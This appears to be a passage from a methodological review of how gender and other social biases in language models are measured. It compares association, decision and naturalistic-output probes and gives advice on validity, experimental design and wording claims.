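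Checks on the Llama models make it less likely that a simple technical fault explains the low correlations. The team inspected the generated texts and found that the models were not repeating one story with small changes. They also tried ten versions of the next-word prompt and ten of each realistic request, and the correlations stayed low. Scores varied more between versions of the next-word prompt than between versions of any one realistic request.

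The neutrality formula has a flaw that these checks don't address. If a model gives half of its characters each gender in the long run, a sample of 30 stories will seldom split exactly 15 to 15. These chance differences don't cancel out, because the formula ignores the direction of each gap. The balanced model would score about 0.14 on average with 30 texts per occupation and about 0.10 with 64, the number that Flan-PaLM wrote. The next-word test avoids this error because researchers read the probabilities directly. The error shrinks as the true gap grows, but it could change the ranking of nearly balanced models.

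Lum and colleagues conclude that no evidence yet justifies using standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for bias in real use. The data support this conclusion, but not the stronger claim that benchmark results are unrelated to results on realistic tasks. The realistic tasks also have limits, since the team chose them from media reports about how people use chatbots and did not validate them with parents, designers or teachers.

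### Multiple-choice questions and stories

*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang et al., 2025) turns BBQ questions into stories to test whether models show the same bias when they write as when they answer questions. In one story, a man and a woman have both left graduate school. "One" plans to marry and adopt children, while "the other" has a new opportunity working for an uncle. The model has to continue the story without being told which is which. If it continues with a woman named Emily who always dreamed of having a family, it has used a stereotype to decide.

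Ten models continued two versions of each story that introduced the characters in opposite orders. GPT-4 read the finished stories and answered the original BBQ question about each. A pair counted as neutral if neither story made clear which character was which, or if the model matched "one" and "the other" to the characters in the order they appeared. The bias score was the share of stereotyped results minus the share of counter-stereotyped ones, so it can be compared directly with BBQ's score for ambiguous questions.

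Every model's stories favored stereotypes, with scores from 0.10 to 0.18 in English and from 0.13 to 0.25 in Korean. Jin and colleagues tested whether BBQ scores predicted these results, using a regression that accounts for repeated runs of the same model. The coefficient for bias was 0.015 in English (p = 0.832) and −0.102 in Korean (p = 0.048). When they tested whether accuracy on BBQ predicted the neutrality of the stories, the coefficient was −0.019 in English (p = 0.703) and −0.056 in Korean (p = 0.033).

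The negative Korean results are weak evidence that models with less bias on BBQ write more biased stories, since neither would remain significant after correcting for four tests. The evidence against a strong positive relationship is better, because the English bias result implies a 95 percent interval of about −0.12 to 0.15 for the coefficient. If the BBQ score is the predictor, a 0.1 increase in it would go with an increase of at most about 0.015 in the story score.

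Jin and colleagues report that, within a model family, the more capable models tended to show less bias on BBQ but more in stories. The story scores for two families fit this pattern in Korean but only partly in English.

| Model | Story bias, English | Story bias, Korean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.16 | 0.17 |
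| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The English score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied a great deal between runs, so its place in the ranking is uncertain.

BBQ and the story task differ more in the form of the answer than in realism. BBQ lets a model answer "unknown", while a story usually has to say more about its characters. A model can learn to choose "unknown" without learning to avoid stereotypes in fiction. The story openings are also artificial, because few users would call two characters "one" and "the other" after introducing them as a man and a woman. The study therefore doesn't show whether BBQ scores predict bias in the stories people ask for.

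### Different tasks for the same models

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on three increasingly practical tasks. In the first, the prompt assigned the model an identity, such as "You are a female", and asked exam questions in 18 subjects from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. Only five of 720 comparisons between identities, such as male and female or migrant and refugee, showed significant differences, and two remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

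The second task assigned the identity to the user, and the model judged whether the user's answer to an exam question was right. Only some of the gender differences were significant, but in all of those the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. Sorokovikova and colleagues suggest that training may have made models more agreeable toward groups that are often stereotyped.

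In the third task, a user negotiating pay for a junior or senior job in Denver asked what starting salary to request, and the model replied with a dollar figure. The researchers collected 30 replies for each combination of identity, field and seniority. Of 400 comparisons between identities, 111 showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. In several of these, the models suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men. When the researchers combined identities, the models suggested a significantly higher salary to a male Asian expatriate than to a female Hispanic refugee in 35 of 40 comparisons.

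The exam scores are weak evidence about how a model treats users, even though they suggest that the models ignored gender, because the identity in that task belonged to the model. The grading and salary tasks make a better comparison because the identity belonged to the user in both. Women received more lenient grading but lower salary suggestions. The numbers of significant results don't measure the size of the bias, and the study did not test whether the models with the largest grading gaps also had the largest salary gaps.

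*Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* describes a similar contrast within one model. GPT-4 strongly associated surgeons with men and nurses with women, but it wrote equally strong cover letters for male and female applicants. According to Morehouse and colleagues, the model wrote letters for applicants with different names and then chose which applicant to hire, so it was judging its own letters. This is less of a problem because the study also reports that GPT-4 could evaluate letters reasonably and rated the same information equally for men and women. Still, equally persuasive letters can differ in other ways, such as how often they describe the applicant as a leader.

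Bai and colleagues found that the same model, GPT-4, made discriminatory decisions more often when its word pairings were more stereotyped. Both findings can be true, because Bai and colleagues compared prompts with each other, while the cover letter study tested whether a strong association led to an unequal outcome on average. Bai and colleagues' two tasks also shared a prompt and content, whereas a cover letter request contains no word pairings for the model to continue.

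Lum and colleagues compared tasks that match less closely. Within each of the three Llama models, they checked whether the occupations with the most biased next-word probabilities also had the most biased stories, profiles and paragraphs, and they found no correlation. The positive result from Bai and colleagues may therefore depend on how closely its two tasks match.

### Explanations for the weak relationships

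One explanation for the weak agreement is that the tests measure different constructs. Results from Cao and colleagues support this, because correlations tended to rise when both tests measured toxicity. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues likewise found their clearest relationship where both tests concerned careers. But Lum and colleagues used the same occupations and formulas throughout and still found little agreement. Researchers could divide the construct further, so that the gender of a hero in a children's story and the gender of an imagined software user count as separate biases. They would then have to say in advance which tasks share a construct, since otherwise this explanation could account for any failed prediction.

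Unreliable tests can also hide a relationship. If a test would rank the models differently when repeated with other items, it cannot agree well with anything else. A standard formula gives the correlation that a researcher should expect to observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The person-description test in Guey and colleagues' comparison initially had a reliability of 0.39. If two tests both had that reliability, a perfect true correlation between them would appear as 0.39, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.2.

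Bias scores at the association level can change with the wording of the test sentence. Delobelle and colleagues scored 20 random sets of professions with several sentence templates that were supposed to add no meaning. Scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slightly negative correlation, even though the two templates contain the same words. Results were more stable when the team used the vector for the inserted word instead of one for the whole sentence. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) similarly traces differences between fairness metrics to choices within their formulas. Two tests can therefore disagree because of design choices unrelated to the level of abstraction.

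Sampling error is a less likely explanation for the realistic tasks in the study by Lum and colleagues. With 40 occupations and 30 texts for each, the standard error of the skew score is at most about 0.03. Chance differences between texts would mainly affect the ranking of models whose scores were within a few hundredths of each other.

The small number of models is a more serious problem. The table shows how large a correlation must be to be significant at the 5 percent level, and roughly how often each comparison would detect a true correlation of 0.5.

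| Comparison | Models | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delobelle and colleagues | 5 | 0.88 | 12% |
| Lum and colleagues, next-word test | 7 | 0.79 | 20% |
| Cao and colleagues, generated text | 12 | 0.58 | 38% |
| Cao and colleagues, classification | 19 | 0.46 | 59% |

A study would need about 30 models for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. If unreliable tests reduced that correlation to 0.2, it would need nearly 200. Even these estimates are too low, because they assume the models are independent. The seven models in the next-word comparison came from only two families, and models in a family share much of their training.

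Morehouse and colleagues favor the explanation that developers have trained models to avoid bias in some tasks and not in others. AI Snake Oil's *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias* reports, for example, that ChatGPT, when first released, refused questions about hiring scientists based on race and gender but produced stereotypes when a user asked for computer code to rate scientists by the same characteristics. OpenAI soon fixed this. Such fixes could lower the score on one test without changing the score on a related one.

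Intrinsic scores were already poor predictors of task bias in static word embeddings, BERT and GPT-2, which were never trained against biased answers as chatbots are. Targeted training therefore can't explain these earliest results, but it may add to the disagreement in newer models. A researcher could test this by giving the same probes to models before and after that training. If the training adds to the disagreement, the probes should agree better on the versions without it. Lum and colleagues used the chat versions of Llama 2, so their results don't allow this comparison.

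No single explanation fits all the studies. Mismatched tests account for part of what Cao and colleagues found. Delobelle and colleagues and Lum and colleagues used samples so small that they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But noise and small samples probably don't explain everything, since results from the instruments that Guey and colleagues compared agreed no better when the team added more models.

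### The four predictions of EcoLevels

Morehouse and colleagues derive four predictions from EcoLevels. Nobody appears to have set out to test all four, but existing results bear on each.

One prediction is that, within a given model, probes of similar constructs should agree more when they are at the same level than when they are at different levels. Morehouse and colleagues reason that training against bias should affect probes at one level in similar ways. The results from Lum and colleagues do not fit this prediction well. The average correlation between the realistic tasks was about 0.09, no higher than the 0.12 between those tasks and the next-word test. This evidence is indirect because it compares rankings of models, while the prediction is about agreement within one model. A direct test would score many occupations in a single model with at least two probes at each level, then check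 whether the scores agree more within levels than between them.

Association-level probes should match the real workforce most closely, because prompts without a specific task are presumably less exposed to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between word vectors and US labor data, but this supports the prediction only indirectly, since static vectors fall outside the three levels. Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested which pronouns GPT-4 and three other models choose for occupations with mostly men, mostly women or a balance of both. That design could show how closely one kind of probe follows the workforce, but testing the prediction also requires probing the same occupations at the other levels.

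*How far can bias go?* compares gender-occupation bias in the outputs of the model OLMo with bias in Dolma, the text used to train it. If that text overrepresents male doctors relative to their share of the profession, a probe's results could match the text but not the workforce. A test of whether results at one level predict results at another should therefore measure both the text and the workforce.

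**Probes that are more sensitive to RLHF should vary more between models.** Developers apply this training differently, and Morehouse and colleagues expect them to focus it on important subjects such as elections and job applications, on disadvantaged groups, and on topics that are easy to identify by keywords. Hiring audits offer some support. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that GPT-3.5 favored men while most later models favored women. But VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment by An and colleagues, with about 361,000 invented résumés and five models, in which leading models systematically favored women and put Black men at a disadvantage. The models shared this pattern, although the size of the bias could still differ between them.

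Neither study fully tests the prediction, because that would require a comparison with a subject that developers have mostly ignored. The prediction may also hold only temporarily. If every developer eventually trains its models to pass the same kind of test, the scores should converge instead of spreading out.

Morehouse and colleagues expect bias to be weaker for prominent groups and in high-stakes settings, especially in naturalistic output, because developers and the law pay more attention to race, gender, hiring and elections than to subjects such as age, weight or disability. The English stories in the study by Jin and colleagues partly fit this prediction. Bias was highest for age, followed by religion, disability, socioeconomic status and gender identity, so race was not among the top five. In the word pairings that Bai and colleagues collected, race had the strongest bias and religion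 the weakest. Training that reduced racial bias in longer text could explain this contrast, but the two studies used different models and items. Stereotypes about age may also be more common in the training text.

The results for high-stakes settings are less favorable. Sorokovikova and colleagues found far more significant differences in salary advice than in exam scores, although pay has greater consequences for users. An and colleagues found bias in hiring, which Morehouse and colleagues give as an example of a closely watched subject. Developers may have focused more on decisions about applicants than on advice for them, which would explain the salary result but not the hiring one. A study could separate the effect of the setting from that of the group by asking for the same kind of text about the same people in several settings, such as references for a job, a rental application and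 a sports club.

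## Choosing a probe for a claim and wording the result

Results at one level are a poor guide to results at another, so a researcher needs to know what a study should show before choosing a probe. Morehouse and colleagues propose a procedure with four steps:

1. Set the scope. Decide whether the project concerns one social category or several, and one setting, such as hiring, or many.
2. Write a specific research question. "Do language models have gender biases?" could lead to almost any probe, while "Do language models reinforce gender-occupation stereotypes?" names a construct.
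3. Identify the intended implications. Decide whether the results should reveal bias in the data behind a model or risks to the people who use it.
4. Select probes that fit the scope and the implications and have strong ecological validity, which means that they closely approximate the task in the research question.

WinoBias has strong ecological validity for studying how models interpret pronouns, but not for studying hiring. Ecological validity also applies to the choice of model and settings. For a study of risks to job seekers, Morehouse and colleagues suggest consulting conversation logs to find out which models people use most for job-related tasks.

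### The procedure applied to two questions

Morehouse and colleagues try the procedure on their table of 24 probes for gender bias, with one question about associations and another about harm to job candidates. The number of remaining probes falls as follows.

| Stage | Do models link occupations with gender? | Can models disadvantage job candidates? |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the whole table | 24 | 24 |
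| Keep the level that fits the question | 12 (association) | 7 (naturalistic output) |
| Remove probes with unsuitable content or format | 6 | 5 |
| Keep the closest to the task | 2 | 4 |

For the question about occupations, they exclude sentence completions and probes that involve personality traits, such as one asking whether "he" or "she" is the most empathetic person. From the six that remain, they choose WinoGender and the word-pairing exercise. Both compare how strongly an occupation is linked with men and with women, and both let the researcher choose the occupations. WinoGender signals gender with pronouns and the word-pairing exercise uses names, so if their results agree, the choice of signal is unlikely to explain them.

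For the question about job candidates, they remove probes in which the model writes a biography or a dialogue between a man and a woman. That leaves reference letters, interview answers, cover letters and two résumé tests. They drop the reference letters because the other four seem closer to the task.

This last cut is debatable because it's unclear from the question who is using the model. A model can disadvantage candidates by judging them unfairly or by giving some of them worse help. If the claim concerns an employer's screening tool, the two résumé tests fit best and the interview answers are irrelevant. If it concerns documents that people write with a model's help, there is no clear reason to drop reference letters. A better question would name the user and the task, such as "Does this model give lower scores to women's résumés when a recruiter screens applicants for nursing jobs?"

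Because the claim says that models "can" disadvantage candidates, one convincing case would establish it, but finding no bias with all four probes would not refute it.

Researchers should record which probes they chose and why before they see any results. Morehouse and colleagues observe that earlier studies found strong gender bias with the probes chosen for the first question and no significant bias with those chosen for the second. Someone who tried both kinds and then decided which was more relevant could reach either conclusion.

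### Matching the probe to the claim

The procedure relies on the correspondence principle, the idea that a general measure only weakly predicts a specific behavior. *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) describes attitudes and behaviors by four elements: action, target, context and time. For example, a person might enroll (action) in a continuing education course (target) at a local college (context) next term (time). The review found strong relationships between attitudes and behavior only when at least the action and the target matched. To predict enrollment, a researcher should therefore ask what people think of enrolling in the course rather than of education in general.

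The best evidence comes from studies that varied how closely the attitude measure matched the behavior and kept everything else the same. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of eight such studies. Attitudes toward a specific behavior correlated with that behavior at 0.54, compared with 0.13 for general attitudes.

Morehouse and colleagues illustrate the correspondence principle with a different study, about discrimination against Black hairstyles. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* (Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji, 2021) described the case of Chastity Jones, a Black woman who lost a job offer because she refused to cut off her dreadlocks. Participants rated how far they agreed with Jones or with the company. They also took two Implicit Association Tests, one about straight and curly hair on drawings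 of Black women and the other about White and Black people in general. Under the correspondence principle, the hair test should have predicted opinions about the case better than the general test.

The table gives each test's standardized coefficient among White American participants, after accounting for the other test and for what participants said openly about such hairstyles.

| Study | Participants | Hair test | Race test |
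|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3 | 507 | 0.12 (p = 0.033) | 0.09 (p = 0.078) |
| Study 4 | 978 | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.10 (p = 0.005) |

Morehouse and colleagues report that the hair test was the stronger predictor, but the evidence for this is weak. In Study 3, only the hair test was a statistically significant predictor, but the two tests' coefficients were almost equal. In Study 4, which was larger and preregistered, both tests predicted opinions about equally well. When Kurdi and colleagues pooled their studies, the coefficients differed by only 0.02 (p = 0.61). They question whether the principle applies straightforwardly to implicit attitudes, though they suggest that hair may be too central to people's image of Black women for this to be a good test of it.

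The strong evidence that a closer match predicts better concerns attitudes that people state openly, whereas many association-level bias probes imitate implicit tests. Matching a probe to a claim still makes sense, but a researcher can't assume that it will improve prediction.

### Bringing a prompt closer to hiring

The same four elements can show how close a test is to an application. The table compares a claim about an employer's screening tool with three tests: the original word-pairing prompt, Morehouse and colleagues' edited version, which asks for a person to hire, and a résumé rating.

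| | Action | Target | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about a screening tool | Invite or reject | Applicants with résumés | The employer's instructions and job description |
| "Pick a word" | Write a name after a word | Names | None |
| "Pick a person to hire" | Choose someone to hire | Names | Hiring, with no details |
| Résumé rating | Give a score | Applicants with résumés | A job description |

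The edit brings the action closer to the one in the claim, but the model still has only the candidates' names. A résumé rating matches the target much better, although scoring a candidate is not quite the same as inviting one. The fourth element, time, corresponds to the model version, since an update can change the result.

If the score changes after the edit, the request itself affects the score. The researcher could next add a line about each candidate's qualifications, then a full résumé, then the employer's instructions, and note which additions change the gender gap. This would be more informative than comparing only the first and last versions, which differ in all of these ways at once.

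Research on attitudes suggests that a general measure can also be compared with many behaviors instead of one. Ajzen and colleagues describe a study in which people reported which of 100 religious behaviors they had performed. General attitudes toward religion usually predicted individual behaviors poorly, but their correlations with the total ranged from 0.61 to 0.71. By analogy, an association score might predict a model's average bias over many realistic tasks better than its bias in a single task, such as writing a bedtime story.

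The studies of transfer between levels mostly compared one test with one task, so they leave this possibility open. But averaging works only if the tasks measure something in common. The three realistic tasks in the study by Lum and colleagues had an average correlation with one another of about 0.09. If that figure is typical, a researcher would have to average about 24 tasks to reach a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum.

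### Evidence that a score measures the construct

A close match makes a probe a reasonable choice, but the researcher still needs evidence that its score measures the intended construct. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four parts. The background concept is the broad idea, such as unfairness in hiring. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as a difference in invitation rates between identical applications under men's and women's names. The instrument is the procedure, which here includes the prompts, names, résumés and scoring rule. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

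People may disagree about a bias result because they define bias differently or because they doubt the test. Job applicants or regulators don't need to know how the test works to help decide whether a model that favors women is biased. A doubt about the test might be whether the chosen names signal gender clearly. If a paper presents only a score, readers can't easily tell which definition the researchers adopted.

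*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) shows what can happen when a convenient measure replaces the construct. Some American health systems used predicted medical costs to decide which patients most needed extra care. Black patients had lower costs than White patients with similar needs, partly because they had less access to care. In one system, only 18 percent of the patients selected for extra help were Black. Testing a model's word associations instead of its hiring decisions could mislead an employer in a similar way.

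Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking reliability as well as several aspects of validity. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. They give the example of a New York teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, an implausible change for an experienced teacher. Researchers can check a bias probe's reliability by repeating it on the same version of a model with equivalent names and wordings.

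**Convergent validity** is the extent to which a score agrees with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach add that those other measures must already be well validated. Two tools that predict crime from arrest records may agree because both inherit the same errors in policing, and two association probes built from one word list may agree because they share those words. The near-zero agreement that Guey and colleagues found among bias instruments is a failure of convergent validity if they are all meant to measure one construct. If they measure different constructs, the mistake is giving them the same name.

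**Predictive validity** is how well a score predicts something that is related to the construct but not part of the measure. A good test of a word-pairing score would be whether it predicts decisions about résumés that contain none of the listed words. The decision prompts from Bai and colleagues do contain listed words.

A score should also have discriminant validity, meaning it does not correlate with unrelated things, such as how common the names in the prompts are.

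A human test adapted for models needs its own evidence of validity, however well regarded the original is. *Construct validity in psychological tests* (Feest, 2020) finds little theoretical agreement about what implicit tests measure even in people, and notes that they appear to predict behavior poorly. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. Scoring methods need the same examination, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges. If a study uses a model to score reference letters, it needs evidence that both the prompts and the judge are valid.

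### Claims that each level can support

The next table gives typical claims about gender and surgery, assuming the researcher has used several wordings and enough data to rule out chance.

| Level | Supportable claim | Claim that needs more evidence | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal representations | The model's hidden states contain information about a surgeon's gender | The model uses this information when it judges surgeons | Changes to the hidden states that alter its judgments more than random changes do |
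| Association | The model links "surgeon" with men in word pairings | The model prefers men when it chooses a surgeon | Decisions by the same model about candidates with stated qualifications |
| Task-dependent decision | The model favors men in this choice, with this answer format | The model favors men when recruiters use it | Realistic recruiting prompts, including other formats |
| Naturalistic output | The model's reference letters describe male surgeons as leaders more often | Female surgeons lose jobs because of these letters | An experiment in which employers read the letters and choose candidates |

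A claim about training data needs further evidence, whatever the level of the probe. A strong association between surgeons and men might come from the text the model learned from, but later training could also have changed it. The direct way to find out is to examine the text, which is possible only if the developer has released it.

Claims about internal representations are easy to overstate because a linear probe can succeed for several reasons. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses this problem in research on whether models have beliefs. Researchers train a classifier to separate true from false statements using a model's hidden states. The classifier may have found how the model represents truth, or something that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed. One early classifier, trained on affirmative statements,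 failed on statements containing a negation.

A similar doubt applies to the expertise direction that Fuentes and Mueller computed from expert- and novice-sounding sentences. It might reflect formal vocabulary as well as competence. A researcher could check by writing expert sentences in casual language and novice sentences in formal language, then seeing whether the score depends on competence or formality.

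Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe behavior in many contexts to rule out such alternatives, although they still see value in internal methods. This is good advice for claims about how a model treats people. But to show that training left information about gender in the hidden states, researchers need to measure those states directly, because the model's text alone could not establish it.

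### Explaining a conflict between two results

When two studies disagree, Morehouse and colleagues recommend looking for boundary conditions, the circumstances that make an effect appear or disappear. The surgeon and résumé studies from the beginning of this report differ in at least five ways, any of which could be a boundary condition.

| Feature | Surgeon and nurse pairings | Résumé scores |
|---|---|---|
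| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Request | Match people with jobs | Rate a candidate |
| Information about the person | Little beyond a name | A name and a résumé |
| Comparison | Pairing invites a comparison | One candidate at a time |
| Answer | A pairing | A score from 1 to 100 |

The difference in models has to be eliminated first, because it could explain everything else. Ajzen and colleagues recount a 1934 study that raised the same problem in psychology. The sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and nearly every hotel and restaurant served them courteously. When LaPiere later wrote to the same places, almost all replied that they would not accept Chinese guests. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple, so the apparent conflict between attitudes and behavior may have come from comparing different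 people. A study of boundary conditions should therefore give every task to the same model, then repeat the experiment on other models.

Two of the explanations above are especially plausible here. A résumé may leave the model less to infer, and developers may have trained models to be careful about hiring. An experiment can tell these explanations apart by varying the information and the request independently.

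Each prompt would present one man and one woman and ask for one name. Half the prompts would ask which person the model associates with a job, and the other half would ask which one it would hire. In each half, some prompts would give only the names, and others would add a résumé for each person, with the two résumés equally strong. The researcher would use the same jobs throughout, swap the names between the résumés, and present each pair in both orders. The outcome would be the share of answers that fit the stereotype, such as a man for surgeon or a woman for nurse, with refusals counted separately. A share of 0.50 would mean no overall lean.

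Suppose the results were as follows.

| Request | Names only | Names and résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Associate with a job | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Hire for a job | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The effect of adding résumés is the difference between the column averages:

(0.90 + 0.85)/2 − (0.55 + 0.52)/2 = 0.34

The effect of asking about hiring is the difference between the row averages:

(0.90 + 0.55)/2 − (0.85 + 0.52)/2 = 0.04

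In this example, information about the candidates is the boundary condition, and mentioning hiring hardly matters. If both association results were high and both hiring results were near 0.50, the request would be the better explanation. That pattern would be consistent with developers having trained the model to be careful about hiring, but would not prove it. If only the prompts with both hiring and résumés gave a balanced result, neither change alone would be enough.

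This last pattern is an interaction, where the effect of one change depends on the other, and it takes more data to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.10, a study needs about 200 independent answers in each of the four conditions. For an interaction of 0.10, it needs nearly 800 per condition. It also needs many names, jobs and wordings to keep the answers close to independent.

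The experiment does not test the last two differences between the original studies, the use of a comparison and the form of the answer, because every prompt asks for a choice between two people. A follow-up could have the model score the same candidates one at a time. If the gap shrank, the earlier conflict might be due as much to these two differences as to the level of abstraction.

Morehouse and colleagues also recommend designing experiments that are worth publishing whatever the result. This experiment qualifies because any clear pattern would rule out at least one explanation. A study designed only to show that a model is biased would be harder to publish if it found no bias, which could tempt the researcher to keep trying prompts until one showed a gap.

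### Rewriting two conclusions

A supportable conclusion names the model, the task and the groups, and gives the size of the difference with its uncertainty. The opening example could lead readers to two conclusions that go further than the evidence supports.

"GPT-4 discriminates against female surgeons" is a claim about decisions, but the study found this pattern in pairings. A better version would be: "When GPT-4 matched people with jobs, it linked surgeons with men and nurses with women. In the same study, it wrote equally strong cover letters for men and women." The second sentence belongs in the conclusion because readers would otherwise assume that the association affected the model's other work.

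**"GPT-3.5 has no gender bias in hiring."** The résumé study tested one part of hiring and found a small difference that just missed statistical significance. A better version would be: "When asked to rate from 1 to 100 how likely it was to offer an interview, GPT-3.5 scored résumés for ten occupations 0.28 points lower on average under women's names. The 95 percent interval runs from about zero to 0.56 points in favor of men."

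The interval can be approximated from the reported p-value of 0.052. It is more useful than "no significant difference" because it shows how large a gap is consistent with the data. A half-point gap may be trivial if a recruiter reads every application, but it could matter if software ranks hundreds of similar candidates and keeps only the top few.

Specific wording also makes a study easier to find. In January 2025, Morehouse and colleagues got 4.4 million results on Google Scholar for "gender bias in psychology" and about 12,500 for "gender-occupation bias in psychology". A paper that reports only "significant gender bias" is harder to find among the larger set of results, and its readers have to work out which bias the phrase refers to.

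### Why not simply test the intended use?

One objection to choosing among levels is that researchers could test a model directly on the task they care about. Morehouse and colleagues agree that this is reasonable when the use is narrow. A company that wants to screen nursing applicants with a model should test it on nursing applications, using the company's own prompt. A word-pairing score would add little to the company's decision.

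Defenders of association-level probes argue that bias is a property of a model and worth studying for its own sake, which is a good reason to run these probes. They also argue that developers cannot test every use before release, because most language models are general-purpose systems. This argument is weaker, because being unable to test every use doesn't make an abstract probe a good substitute for the untested ones. Because the evidence of transfer between levels is weak, a developer would do better to test a varied sample of realistic tasks, chosen for how common they are and how much harm they could do.

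Even a single intended use calls for more than one test. Friedman and Duede list four features of a model's setting that researchers can vary: its training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and the earlier conversation it can see. For example, a recruiting assistant that searches the web for candidates could find information about their gender that is missing from their résumés. A test that used résumés alone would miss this, even if the résumés were realistic.

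### Will lower-level probes become obsolete?

Another objection is that developers increasingly train models to give neutral answers, so association and decision probes will stop finding anything. Morehouse and colleagues reply that people can write an unlimited number of prompts, and no principled method exists for correcting bias in all of them. They add that realistic tasks usually require more text, which makes them expensive to run at scale. Counting only the model's output, one 300-word letter costs as much as hundreds of one-word answers.

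The objection holds for some individual tests. For example, BBQ's ambiguous questions no longer distinguish most recent Claude models, although they can still show whether an update has made a model worse. Researchers can write new items, or remove the neutral option as Abdullah X did in the study of surnames. If they remove it, they should report that the model had to choose one of the remaining answers.

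Simple probes are easy to run, which makes them useful for finding problems, especially across many groups and occupations, but that ease doesn't justify relying on them to rule bias out. A researcher could test 500 occupations with word pairings and then request reference letters for the 20 with the largest gaps. The researcher should also request letters for some occupations chosen at random from the other 480, because word pairings would miss a bias that appears only in longer text.
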